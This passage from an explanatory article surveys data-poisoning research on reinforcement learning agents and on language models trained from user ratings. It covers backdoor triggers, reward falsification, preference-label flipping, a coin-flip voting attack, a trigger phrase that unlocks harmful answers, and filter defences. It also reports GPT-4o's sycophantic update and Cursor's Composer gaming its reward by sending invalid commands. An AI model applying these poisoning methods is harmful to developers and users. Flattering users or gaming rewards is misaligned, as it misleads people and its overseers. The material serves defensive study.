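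Foley and colleagues also used a faint pattern of vertical lines as a trigger. After training on data in which 5% of the screens were altered, Breakout agents chose the attacker's action at least 97% of the time when the pattern appeared. Their scores dropped only slightly.

The attack depended on access to the victim's current weights. An attacker that designed its changes using a different agent's weights failed to induce the chosen action in Breakout, even after altering every training screen. The learning algorithm also discards experience from older policies, so the attacker has to keep producing new poison as the agent changes. A stranger on the game server would rarely have this much access.

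In a two-player game, however, the trigger can be a sequence of moves. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BackdooRL, that trained a victim to fail when its opponent made a particular series of moves. Tests against ordinary opponents could easily miss this fault, because few of them would play that series. Hidden faults can also carry over to physical machines. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates one on a small wheeled robot, using a printed pattern as the trigger.

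Further training on clean data can strengthen a hidden fault. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted an unwanted behavior in two language models so weakly that it appeared in at most 0.2% of responses. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on clean data. Because the behavior helped the models earn rewards, its frequency on training inputs rose to between 40% and 98%. When the researchers used fewer poisoned examples to plant the behavior, it didn't become more frequent.

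## How much damage has poisoning done in experiments?

In experiments, poisoning has caused damage ranging from delayed learning to an almost total loss of performance. The worst losses came from attackers who could falsify an agent's observations or rewards. Someone who can only play against the agent can do neither, so these results don't directly measure the risk of online adversarial training.

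### A network defender that keeps training

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, ran the experiment closest to that situation. Their agent defends a computer network against an intruder. They assume the agent keeps collecting data and updating its policy while it works, so an intruder who can falsify the data can also influence what the agent learns.

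The researchers emulated a network of 32 machines (nodes) joined by 48 links. The intruder starts in control of three nodes and spreads from node to node towards a critical server. At each step, the agent sees which nodes appear compromised and which links are on. It can isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the server or do nothing. Its reward depends mainly on whether the server is safe and how many healthy nodes the server can still reach.

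Han's team trained two agents. One used DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and the other used A3C, which learns a policy and value estimates together. Without tampering, the DDQN agent saved 21 nodes and the A3C agent saved 20.

Han and colleagues tested an attacker that reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing those that would most increase the agent's prediction error. The error rose, but the agent still learned the best actions, sometimes after a long delay. Reversing so few rewards may not have changed which action had the highest average. If an attacker reverses 5% of the rewards for every action, each action's average shrinks to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of its true value, so the best action still has the highest average. The attacker in this experiment didn't spread the changes evenly, but it didn't aim them at any particular action either.

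The other attack falsified the agent's observations of the network. After every step, the attacker made one compromised node look healthy and one healthy node look compromised, choosing the nodes that would most reduce the agent's preference for the action it currently considered best. The DDQN agent then saved an average of 3.3 nodes instead of 21, and the A3C agent saved 4.9 instead of 20.

The attacker falsified observations at every step but only 5% of the rewards, so these results don't show that false observations are always worse than false rewards. Behzadan and Munir's Atari agents likewise recovered when an attacker altered a minority of their observations, but not when it altered most of them. False readings also mislead an agent while it acts, whether or not it learns from them. Han and colleagues don't report how many nodes the agents would have saved once the readings were accurate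 again, so part of the loss may have come from misleading the agents as they acted rather than from corrupting what they learned.

The researchers considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control the readings from so many nodes, so they repeated the attack with only two nodes that could falsely appear healthy and two that could falsely appear compromised. The attack did less damage, but the agents still saved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without it. Both nodes that could falsely appear healthy were among the three the intruder held from the start. A real intruder might well control what those machines report, but would need some other way to make a healthy machine look compromised.

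The attack also worked without access to the agent's network. An attacker that trained its own agent and used it to choose the false readings did only slightly less damage, even when the two agents used different learning algorithms. The attack did more damage when the attacker knew the best sequence of actions in advance, especially against the DDQN agent.

Limiting the attack to the first three steps of each episode weakened it but didn't stop it. This may be because each agent's best response to the intruder was to isolate four nodes in a row, so three steps covered most of the important decisions.

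Finally, the researchers tried a defence that they call adversarial training, although it works by changing the rewards. Whenever the DDQN agent received a positive reward for an action it hadn't picked at random, they increased that reward by 5%. This countered the attacker's attempts to turn the agent away from actions it had found to be good. The agent became much less vulnerable to the attack with restricted nodes, but the researchers describe the result as preliminary, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

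### Penalties for particular actions

Falsifying a small share of the rewards can do far more damage if the attacker targets particular actions. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker who sees each situation, action and reward but can change only the reward. The attacker doesn't know how the agent learns or how the environment works.

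The attacker begins with a random policy, which assigns an arbitrary action to every situation. In one version, the attacker penalises the agent for taking an action close to the assigned one. The agent learns to avoid these actions, including some it needs. In a maze, for example, it may learn never to take the only turn that leads to the exit. In another version, the attacker penalises every action that isn't close to the assigned one, so the agent learns to behave almost at random.

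Xu and colleagues tested these attacks on four simple control tasks and four simulated robots. The table shows results for Hopper, a one-legged robot trained for 600,000 steps. It compares the version of the attack that penalises the assigned actions with an attack that changes rewards at random steps. Without an attack, TD3 and SAC, two standard learning algorithms, scored 3,502 and 3,496.

| Most steps the attacker could alter | TD3, random steps | TD3, assigned actions | SAC, random steps | SAC, assigned actions |
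|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,468 | 3,463 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,414 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 3,355 | 2,220 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 3,492 | 55 |

Each score is the average performance of the best policy the agent found in each of ten training runs. With penalties on 1% of steps, the TD3 agent therefore never found a policy that came close to its normal performance. The SAC agent's results at 1% varied widely between runs.

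The attacker changed few rewards, but each penalty was 25 points, while the average reward per step in this task can vary by only about 4 points between the best and worst policies. The penalties in the other seven environments were also unusually large for their tasks, because smaller ones might have had no effect.

The attacker needs to alter only a few steps because the agent soon stops taking the penalised actions. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker saved effort in the same way when it taught the agent a target policy. Changing rewards at random steps doesn't steer the agent away from particular actions, because it shifts the apparent reward of every action by the same amount on average. Xu and colleagues prove that these random changes don't help the attacker if all episodes have the same length.

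Tests with reversed rewards support the results from the network defender. When the attacker could reverse the rewards in 1% of steps, the TD3 agent's score on Hopper fell only from 3,502 to 3,157, and the SAC agent's score didn't fall at all. On Halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, two agents lost about 20% of their scores. An attacker who reverses rewards without regard to which actions earned them would have to reverse more than half of the rewards to make the worst policy look like the best.

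The targeted penalties had little effect on one algorithm in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. A larger budget also didn't always do more damage. When the attacker penalised every action except the assigned ones, the TD3 agent on Hopper scored 963 with a budget of 1% of steps and 1,501 with a budget of 2%.

### What an attacker gains from knowing more

Sun and colleagues developed an attack that uses knowledge of the learner to poison only the most vulnerable updates. The attacker could intercept and alter the recorded situations, actions or rewards in a limited number of updates. They tested it on five control tasks, including Hopper and LunarLander, with four learning algorithms.

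This attack reduced the victims' rewards more than random tampering did, and carefully choosing which updates to poison almost always worked better than choosing them at random. In a demonstration on Hopper, the attack stopped the robot from hopping forward, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In some tests, random changes even helped the victim learn. An attacker who could switch between falsifying situations, actions and rewards did more damage than one who could falsify only one of them. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker had to estimate the victim's policy from its experience.

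Xu and colleagues later ran this last version on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. It cut the average reward per episode by 15%, from 30.07 to 25.49. Their own attack cut it by 51%, to 14.75, under the same limits. When the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one, the average fell to −2.16. Knowing how to do the task well was more useful to the attacker here than knowing the learning algorithm. However, the comparison covers only one task and one algorithm, and the researchers were testing a rival's method against their own.

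An attacker can also teach an agent a particular policy without a full description of the environment. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) demonstrated this on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. The attacker sat between the agent and the maze and could rewrite both the reward and the agent's next location. It didn't know the probability that a move would succeed, but it needed to know which locations each move could lead to.

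The agent lost 1 point for each move and 5 for entering an undesirable square, and gained 10 for reaching the exit. Normally it learned to move right from the starting square. The attacker wanted it to move down and reach the exit through the undesirable squares.

The attacker used the agent's experience to estimate the effects of its changes, and adjusted those changes as the agent learned. It raised the reward for going down from the starting location and lowered the reward for going right. Sometimes it also replaced the agent's next location with another that the move could have reached. Over five runs, the agent learned to value going down more than its other options, by the margin the attacker had chosen.

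Li and colleagues don't report how much reward the agent lost by taking this path. Their attacker had no fixed limit on its changes, although it tried to keep them small. In each round of training, the agent also received a record of every possible move from every location. This gave the attacker complete information about the maze, which it wouldn't get from an agent that mostly repeated the same route.

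### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Poisoning can also damage an agent that has already learned a task well. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* tests this on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. In the main experiments, each model had trained on a million clean records and was then updated on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could change the next situation in up to 500 of the new records, but not the actions or rewards.

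The attacker first searched for a false model that made fairly accurate predictions but would lead the agent to plan badly. It then altered the records so that training on them would push the agent's model towards the false one. The attacker needed the model's weights and training method, and a way to edit the stored data. The paper suggests that an attacker might get this access by breaking into the logging system or by working for the developer.

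The agents' returns fell in all 12 tasks, by between 4% and 25%. The largest drop was for a simulated dog learning to run, from 637 to 478. When the researchers installed the false model directly, the dog's return fell to 270, so the poisoned data did less than half as much damage. In two tasks, steering the agent towards a randomly altered model did more harm than steering it towards the carefully chosen one, slightly more in one task and more than twice as much in the other.

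These losses are smaller than those on Hopper, partly because the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection than on causing damage. The researchers tested three ways to catch or limit the attack:

- **Screening the data before training.** A detector compared each recorded next situation with the original model's prediction and added up the differences over a series of steps. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it caught 40% of the poisoned sequences from a careless attacker, with false alarms on 6% of clean ones. Against the stealthy attacker it caught only 8%, little better than guessing.
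- **Discarding suspicious records during training.** A filter called TRIM removed the 20% of records that the original model predicted worst. On a walking task, this made the damage worse. The researchers suspect that the filter removed clean records and left the poisoned ones in place.
- **Checking the model after training.** The poisoned models made less accurate predictions, so an operator could sometimes notice the change. On the pushing task, the average relative error rose from 8.0% to 17.1%. For the running dog it rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%, even though that agent lost the most. By this stage, the agent may already be acting on the poisoned model.

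The researchers hadn't tuned any of these defences to this attack, so the attacker didn't have to adapt to them. A detector designed for the attack might do better. Adding clean records while keeping the number of poisoned records the same also reduced the damage, but didn't eliminate it.

### What could a stranger do?

The results are hard to compare because the attacker's abilities differ so much between studies. The table lists what the attacker could access in each one.

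| Study | What the attacker could change | What the attacker knew | How much it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Signs of rewards | The victim's current estimates | 5% of experience | Delayed learning |
| Han and colleagues | Readings for any two nodes | The victim's network | Every step | 3.3 nodes saved instead of 21 |
| Sun and colleagues | Situations, actions or rewards | The learning algorithm and the victim's experience | A limited number of updates | 15% less reward on Swimmer, in a later test |
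| Xu and colleagues | Rewards | The victim's situations, actions and rewards | 1% of steps | 159 instead of 3,502 on Hopper with TD3 |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards and next situations | Which situations each action could lead to | Any record | The agent took the attacker's path |
| *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* | Recorded next situations | The model's weights and training method | 10% of new records | 4% to 25% lower returns |

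All of these attackers falsified something between the environment and the learner, or in the learner's records. Research in this field usually assumes this kind of attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which studies training on human preferences, summarizes earlier attacks and lists changes to rewards, actions and the environment's dynamics as the common kinds. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which studies agents that adapt to a task while in use, also assumes an attacker who can falsify rewards.

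On the game server, a stranger can't do any of this if the operator protects the scores and records, but can still change what happens in a game. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse learning to find cheese in a maze. Someone could put a second piece of cheese in the maze during training and remove it later. The mouse might keep looking for the missing piece, although everything it experienced was real. Sun and colleagues consider such changes to the environment more powerful than false records and harder to defend against.

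Targeted penalties worked better than random ones, and the same should be true when an attacker poisons an agent by playing against it. An opponent who plays badly at random would mostly add noise to the agent's experience. One who always punishes the same good move, or always loses to the same bad one, gives the agent a consistent reason to change its policy. Even a weak player can make a bad move look good by losing on purpose, but making a good move look bad is harder because the player has to win after the agent makes it.

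The size of the damage doesn't carry over as easily. The stranger can't impose a penalty several times larger than any normal reward, since the worst result the agent can get is a loss. The small budgets in these experiments are also misleading. The attacker on Hopper saw every step, so it could spend its whole budget on the actions it wanted to penalise, whereas a stranger who plays 1% of the games can't influence the other 99%. In the earlier example with actions A and B, if a stranger holds A's reward at 0 in 1% of the rounds where the agent plays A, A's average reward falls only from 1 to 0.99, still far above B's 0.6.

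This protection is weaker in unusual positions, which are the ones online adversarial training is supposed to help with. If ordinary players almost never build a particular ring of stones, a stranger who plays 1% of the games may provide nearly all of the agent's experience of it. The stranger could then teach the agent the wrong reply and exploit that mistake later.

Experiments with attackers who act only by playing the game, such as Garcia Segura and colleagues' study of language models, show that this kind of steering is possible. But the victims in that study trained only against their attacker. To estimate the risk on a public server, researchers would have to mix games against a few such opponents into a much larger number of ordinary games, and none of these studies did so.

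## Are language models that learn from their users exposed to the same risk?

Language models that learn from their users face the same risk, and in one way they are more exposed. Their users often supply the score, by rating answers or accepting suggestions, while a stranger on the game server can choose moves but can't change the score. In experiments, a few hundred hostile ratings have trained small models to make false claims and write insecure code. However, nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate attack of this kind on a deployed product.

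### Which products learn from their users?

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on the suggestions that users accept and reject, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025). Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Cursor releases a new version, records how users respond to it and uses those records for the next step of training. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

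By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious faults.

OpenAI has updated ChatGPT less often. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release in May 2024. The April 2025 update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as one of its rewards. GitHub also trains the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions with reinforcement learning and updates it frequently, but that doesn't show that the reward comes from users' choices.

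Cursor and OpenAI collect this feedback to make their products more useful rather than to make them resist attacks, but anyone who uses such a product may influence what it learns. Cursor updates its models every few hours, which comes close to the continual learning that online adversarial training requires. OpenAI's updates are closer to offline training, but an attacker can still poison the ratings it collects for the next version.

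### How a click changes the weights

Jackson and colleagues explain Tab's training with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions that users accept at least 25% of the time. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other things, such as the size of the suggestion.

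A *policy gradient* algorithm then turns these rewards into changes to the model's weights. It moves the weights in the direction given by the average of

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

R is the reward for making suggestion a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that makes that suggestion more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in this direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction.

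We can use the same reward to calculate what share of the responses attackers would need to provide. Suppose honest users accept a faulty suggestion 20% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If attackers provide a share f of the responses and always accept, the overall acceptance rate is 0.2(1 − f) + f, which passes 25% when f exceeds 6.25%. To suppress a good suggestion that honest users accept 40% of the time, attackers who always reject it would need to provide a larger share, over 37.5%.

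Few attackers could reach even the lower figure across the whole product. A thousand accounts each making a thousand requests a day would produce only 0.25% of Tab's traffic. But they might produce most of the requests involving a rarely used software library, as a stranger on the game server might provide most of the agent's experience of a rare position.

Attackers may also be able to falsify their responses. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system. A plugin in the user's editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user does something else or waits ten seconds. The system uses these reports directly as rewards, so someone who altered the plugin could send false reports without using the editor to code.

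Chatbots usually learn from ratings in a different way. In *preference training*, the data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. One method first trains a *reward model* to score answers, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other one. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A related method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. If someone swaps the labels, all these methods train the model towards the worse answer.

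### An attack using only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way for users to teach a language model like ChatGPT something new by voting on its answers, even though they can't write those answers themselves. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin, then give a true statement for one result and a false statement for the other. The attacker upvotes the answer when it contains the false statement and downvotes it when it contains the true one.

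In one test, the attacker tried to make a model treat an invented African animal, called a wag, as real. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of two-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an operator relying on that test would have missed the problem.

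Adding more ordinary ratings gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false news in 73% of questions, compared with 34% before the attack. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the total. They suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other things and don't counteract them.

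The two-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even with 40% of the ratings poisoned in sets of up to 5,000. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack also had much less effect under DPO, where the researchers report 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

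Insecure code was easier to teach. After training with 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote code that switched off a check on a website's identity in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to replace what it knows.

The researchers built the rating records themselves instead of collecting them from a live product. They checked that models follow the coin-flip prompt, and Qwen 2.5-7B gave the attacker's statement 47% of the time and GPT-5 43%. But they trained only small open models, and a commercial developer may have safeguards that would catch these prompts.

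### Attackers who can change the labels

Other studies assume an attacker who can edit the stored preferences, which requires more access than a user normally has. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." The attacker could poison two stages of training. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers, and the attacker replaced some refusals with harmful answers. In the second, preference training, the attacker added the phrase to some prompts and swapped the labels on the answers to those prompts.

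The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer when the phrase was present.

| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned preference pairs | Preference method | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | DPO | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | DPO | 60.8% |
| None | 5% | PPO | About 0% |

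PPO resisted poisoned preferences much better than DPO did. But when the attacker also poisoned 2% of the refusals, the attack succeeded on larger models trained with PPO. Clean preference training had hidden the fault introduced during fine-tuning without removing it, and the poisoned preferences brought it back. A developer who tested each stage separately would have underestimated the danger.

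An attacker can do more with fewer changes by choosing which labels to swap. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that, in a simplified version of DPO, swapping one label always shifts the training gradient by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. For a pair of answers y and y′, the shift is

±β(ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, y′))

where ψ lists the numerical features of an answer and β is a constant. The attacker needs to find a set of swaps whose shifts add up to the change that would produce the target policy. Using real preference data, the researchers found such sets by swapping 7 labels out of 50 and 10 out of 401. They had chosen the targets so that a solution existed, and for some other targets no small set of swaps would work.

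The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, later tested a far larger attack in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They swapped the labels on 30% of 160,000 pairs, choosing those with the greatest influence. They then measured how much the resulting policy differed from one trained on clean data, with zero meaning the two were identical. The difference was 0.155, or 0.018 if the defender removed the most influential pairs before training. They describe the 30% figure as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks.

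### When outsiders write the training answers

Some projects split reinforcement learning across computers owned by different people. Each computer generates answers to a set of prompts and sends them to the others, and they all train on the combined answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied what a dishonest participant could do in such a project.

The participants used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a score, called its advantage:

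advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and properly formatted, and 0 otherwise. A program checks this, so nobody can falsify the rewards. But every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so an attacker can write a correct answer, add something harmful to it and have the whole text rewarded.

Suppose a prompt gets 12 answers. The attacker supplies three, all correct, and the honest participants supply nine, of which three are correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The attacker wrote a quarter of the answers but half of the rewarded ones. The attacker has the most influence when the honest models are still bad at the task.

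Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on small Qwen models, with one attacker among four participants:

- **A planted phrase.** The attacker began its reasoning with "All hail to the thief". Within about 40 rounds of training, the honest models included the phrase in almost all their answers.
- **False arithmetic.** The honest models learned to write that 2 and 2 make 5 in about 90% of relevant cases.
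- **Unsafe code.** More than half of the honest models' programs loaded a software library that the attacker might control.
- **Long answers.** The honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which would make them more expensive to run.

The attacks still worked when the attacker didn't know the correct answers, because it could ask the model the same question several times and use the most common reply. If participants chose their own prompts, the false arithmetic attack worked almost as well when the attacker controlled a smaller share of the participants, because the attacker supplied every answer to the prompts it chose. If everyone answered the same prompts, the planted phrase stopped spreading when the attacker's share was very low. Two filters blocked most of the attacks, but neither stopped the long answers.

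Accurate rewards don't protect the model in this kind of training because they cover only part of each answer. The agent on the game server has some protection that these models lack because it learns from its own moves rather than copying its opponents'. Blagoev and colleagues knew of a few test deployments of shared training but no active system that paid participants.

### A bad update with no attacker

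Honest users can also push a model towards a bad policy. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the ratings were probably one of several causes. OpenAI also notes that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

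A second reward based on user ratings can change what a model learns. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.5 less than an honest one on the main reward and 0.8 more on user ratings. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.24 lower overall (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8). If the two count equally, it scores 0.15 higher. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because averaging removes random errors but not a preference that many users share.

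OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it. The company had judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

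Cursor found other faults in its rewards. At first, it discarded any training example in which Composer sent an invalid command to another program. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. An attacker who understood such a fault could try to make it worse, and the effects of the attack might look like an ordinary mistake in the reward.

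### Tay and the difference between memory and learning

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a model that hostile users corrupted. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. In a public apology, the company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It didn't explain what the vulnerability was or whether the attack had changed the model's weights. Journalists traced some of the messages to a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay is therefore weak evidence that hostile users can poison a model's training, though it does show that they may arrive within hours of a release.

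Agents with memory can cause a similar confusion. Many agents save notes or past conversations as text and add them to later prompts. If an attacker inserts false instructions into this memory, the agent may behave badly for a long time, even though its weights stay the same. This is closer to a test-time attack than to data poisoning of the model. The operator can undo it by deleting the text, and it affects only users whose prompts include that text.

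A change to the weights can affect everyone who uses the model. Deleting the poisoned ratings doesn't reverse the change, so the operator has to restore an earlier version or retrain the model. If false text in an agent's memory changes how the agent behaves, and the developer then trains the model on those sessions, the model may also learn the bad behaviour.

### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model this way?

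There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately changing a deployed language model's weights through ratings, accepted suggestions or agent sessions. The experiments used models that researchers had trained for the purpose, the GPT-4o update involved no known attacker, and the public record on Tay doesn't show that its weights changed.

Some people do want to poison language models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people had discussed or taken. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning. In communities devoted to arguments about AI, more than half of the actions targeted the web pages that developers collect for *pretraining*, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. For example, some people run services that feed false text or faulty code to the programs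 that collect these pages.

Some of this material has reached collections that developers use. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such services and similar tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. They didn't show that these documents had changed any model's behaviour.

The lack of known cases involving ratings is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult. Outsiders can't inspect the ratings a company trains on. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on general tests as before, so even the company might not notice an attack unless it happened to ask the model about the subject the attacker chose.

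## How can a defender filter poison without discarding useful attacks?

A defender can filter out crude poison, but none of the filters described here can reliably tell harmful data from useful data when both come from genuine games. Attacks are unusual, so a filter that removes unusual records also removes the attacks that online adversarial training needs. Engineers who built spam filters and worm detectors ran into the same problem in the 2000s. Later defences also limit how much any one source can influence training and test each update before release, but these safeguards slow down learning.

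### The same records can support opposite lessons

In the earlier example, an adversary made action A earn 0 for 41 rounds, and the agent switched to action B, which always earned 0.6. Switching was a mistake because the adversary then left and A earned 1 again. But if strangers had found a real weakness in A and kept exploiting it, switching would have been right, and an agent that ignored the 41 rounds would have kept earning 0 instead of 0.6.

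Poison and useful attacks leave identical records. If the adversary only plays legal moves, the records are also accurate, so checking them for tampering won't help. The right response depends on how future opponents will play, which the records don't show. The defender has to guess from something else, such as how surprising a record is or who supplied it.

### Rejecting surprising records

Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested a simple filter on a program that learns to recognise handwritten digits as examples arrive. The program ignores an example with image x and label y if

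f_y(x) < β

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the current program gives to label y, and β is a threshold, set to 0.1 in the experiment. Without the filter, an attacker who supplied 10% of the examples raised the rate of confusion between 6 and 9 from 12% to 25%. The filter removed this effect completely and did no harm when there was no attack.

On the game server, the same filter would discard some of the most useful games. During a cyclic attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It therefore gives the loss that follows a probability below 1%, so a filter with β = 0.1 would discard the game. In general, this filter is more likely to remove evidence of an agent's mistake when the agent is more confident in its mistaken judgement.

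Collinge and colleagues note that a higher threshold makes it harder for the program to adapt to real changes in its data. They didn't test an attacker who knew the threshold, but they expected the filter to push attackers towards subtler and more persistent methods. An attacker might, for instance, send only examples that the program rates slightly above 10%, wait for the program to shift, and then go a little further.

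Collinge and colleagues also tried combining a fast learner (learning rate 0.1) with a slow one (0.0001). A weight λ set how much the combined answer relied on the fast learner, and the program adjusted λ using 200 clean examples that the attacker couldn't alter. When the attacker began to supply 17% of the examples, λ gradually fell from 0.92 to 0.08, so the combined answer relied mostly on the slow learner and the error rate rose much less. Once the fast learner had recovered, λ rose again.

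A low learning rate slows learning from useful attacks as well as from poison. In the earlier Q-learning example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 stopped extending a ring of stones after two losses. With a rate of 0.0001, it would need about 1,700 losses. Testing on the clean examples might not show the benefit of learning faster, because if they contain no rings, they don't measure whether the agent has learned to defend one.

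### Measuring the harm a record does

A filter can estimate whether learning from a record would make the agent worse. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) developed such a test after showing how easily an attacker could ruin the spam filter SpamBayes.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The raw score of a word w is

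P(w) = s / (s + h)

A word's spam score is s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the score of "meeting" rises to 0.68. The scores of thousands of other ordinary words rise too.

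In the experiments, attack messages making up 1% of the training mail caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. But counting messages understates the attacker's influence, because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of the mail, they contained over six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

The *Reject On Negative Impact* defence trains small spam filters with and without each new message and compares their results on 50 other messages. On average, each dictionary-attack message caused at least 6.8 more legitimate messages to be misjudged, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

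The defence failed against a more focused attack. A company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid might send the customer spam containing the competitor's name and products. Training on this spam has little effect on how the filter classifies the test messages, which can't include the bid because it hasn't arrived yet. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in a message changed SpamBayes's classification of it 60% of the time.

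A stranger who teaches the agent the wrong reply to a rare ring of stones would have the same advantage. Ordinary test games contain few such rings, so the test would miss both the harm from a poisoned game and the benefit of a useful one. The test would also take a lot of computation, since Nelson and colleagues trained five extra filters for each message. That much training is easy with a word-counting program but impractical with a large neural network.

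### When the attacker knows the filter

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied four filters against an attacker who knows exactly how they work. The learner was a simple two-class classifier that updates after each example.

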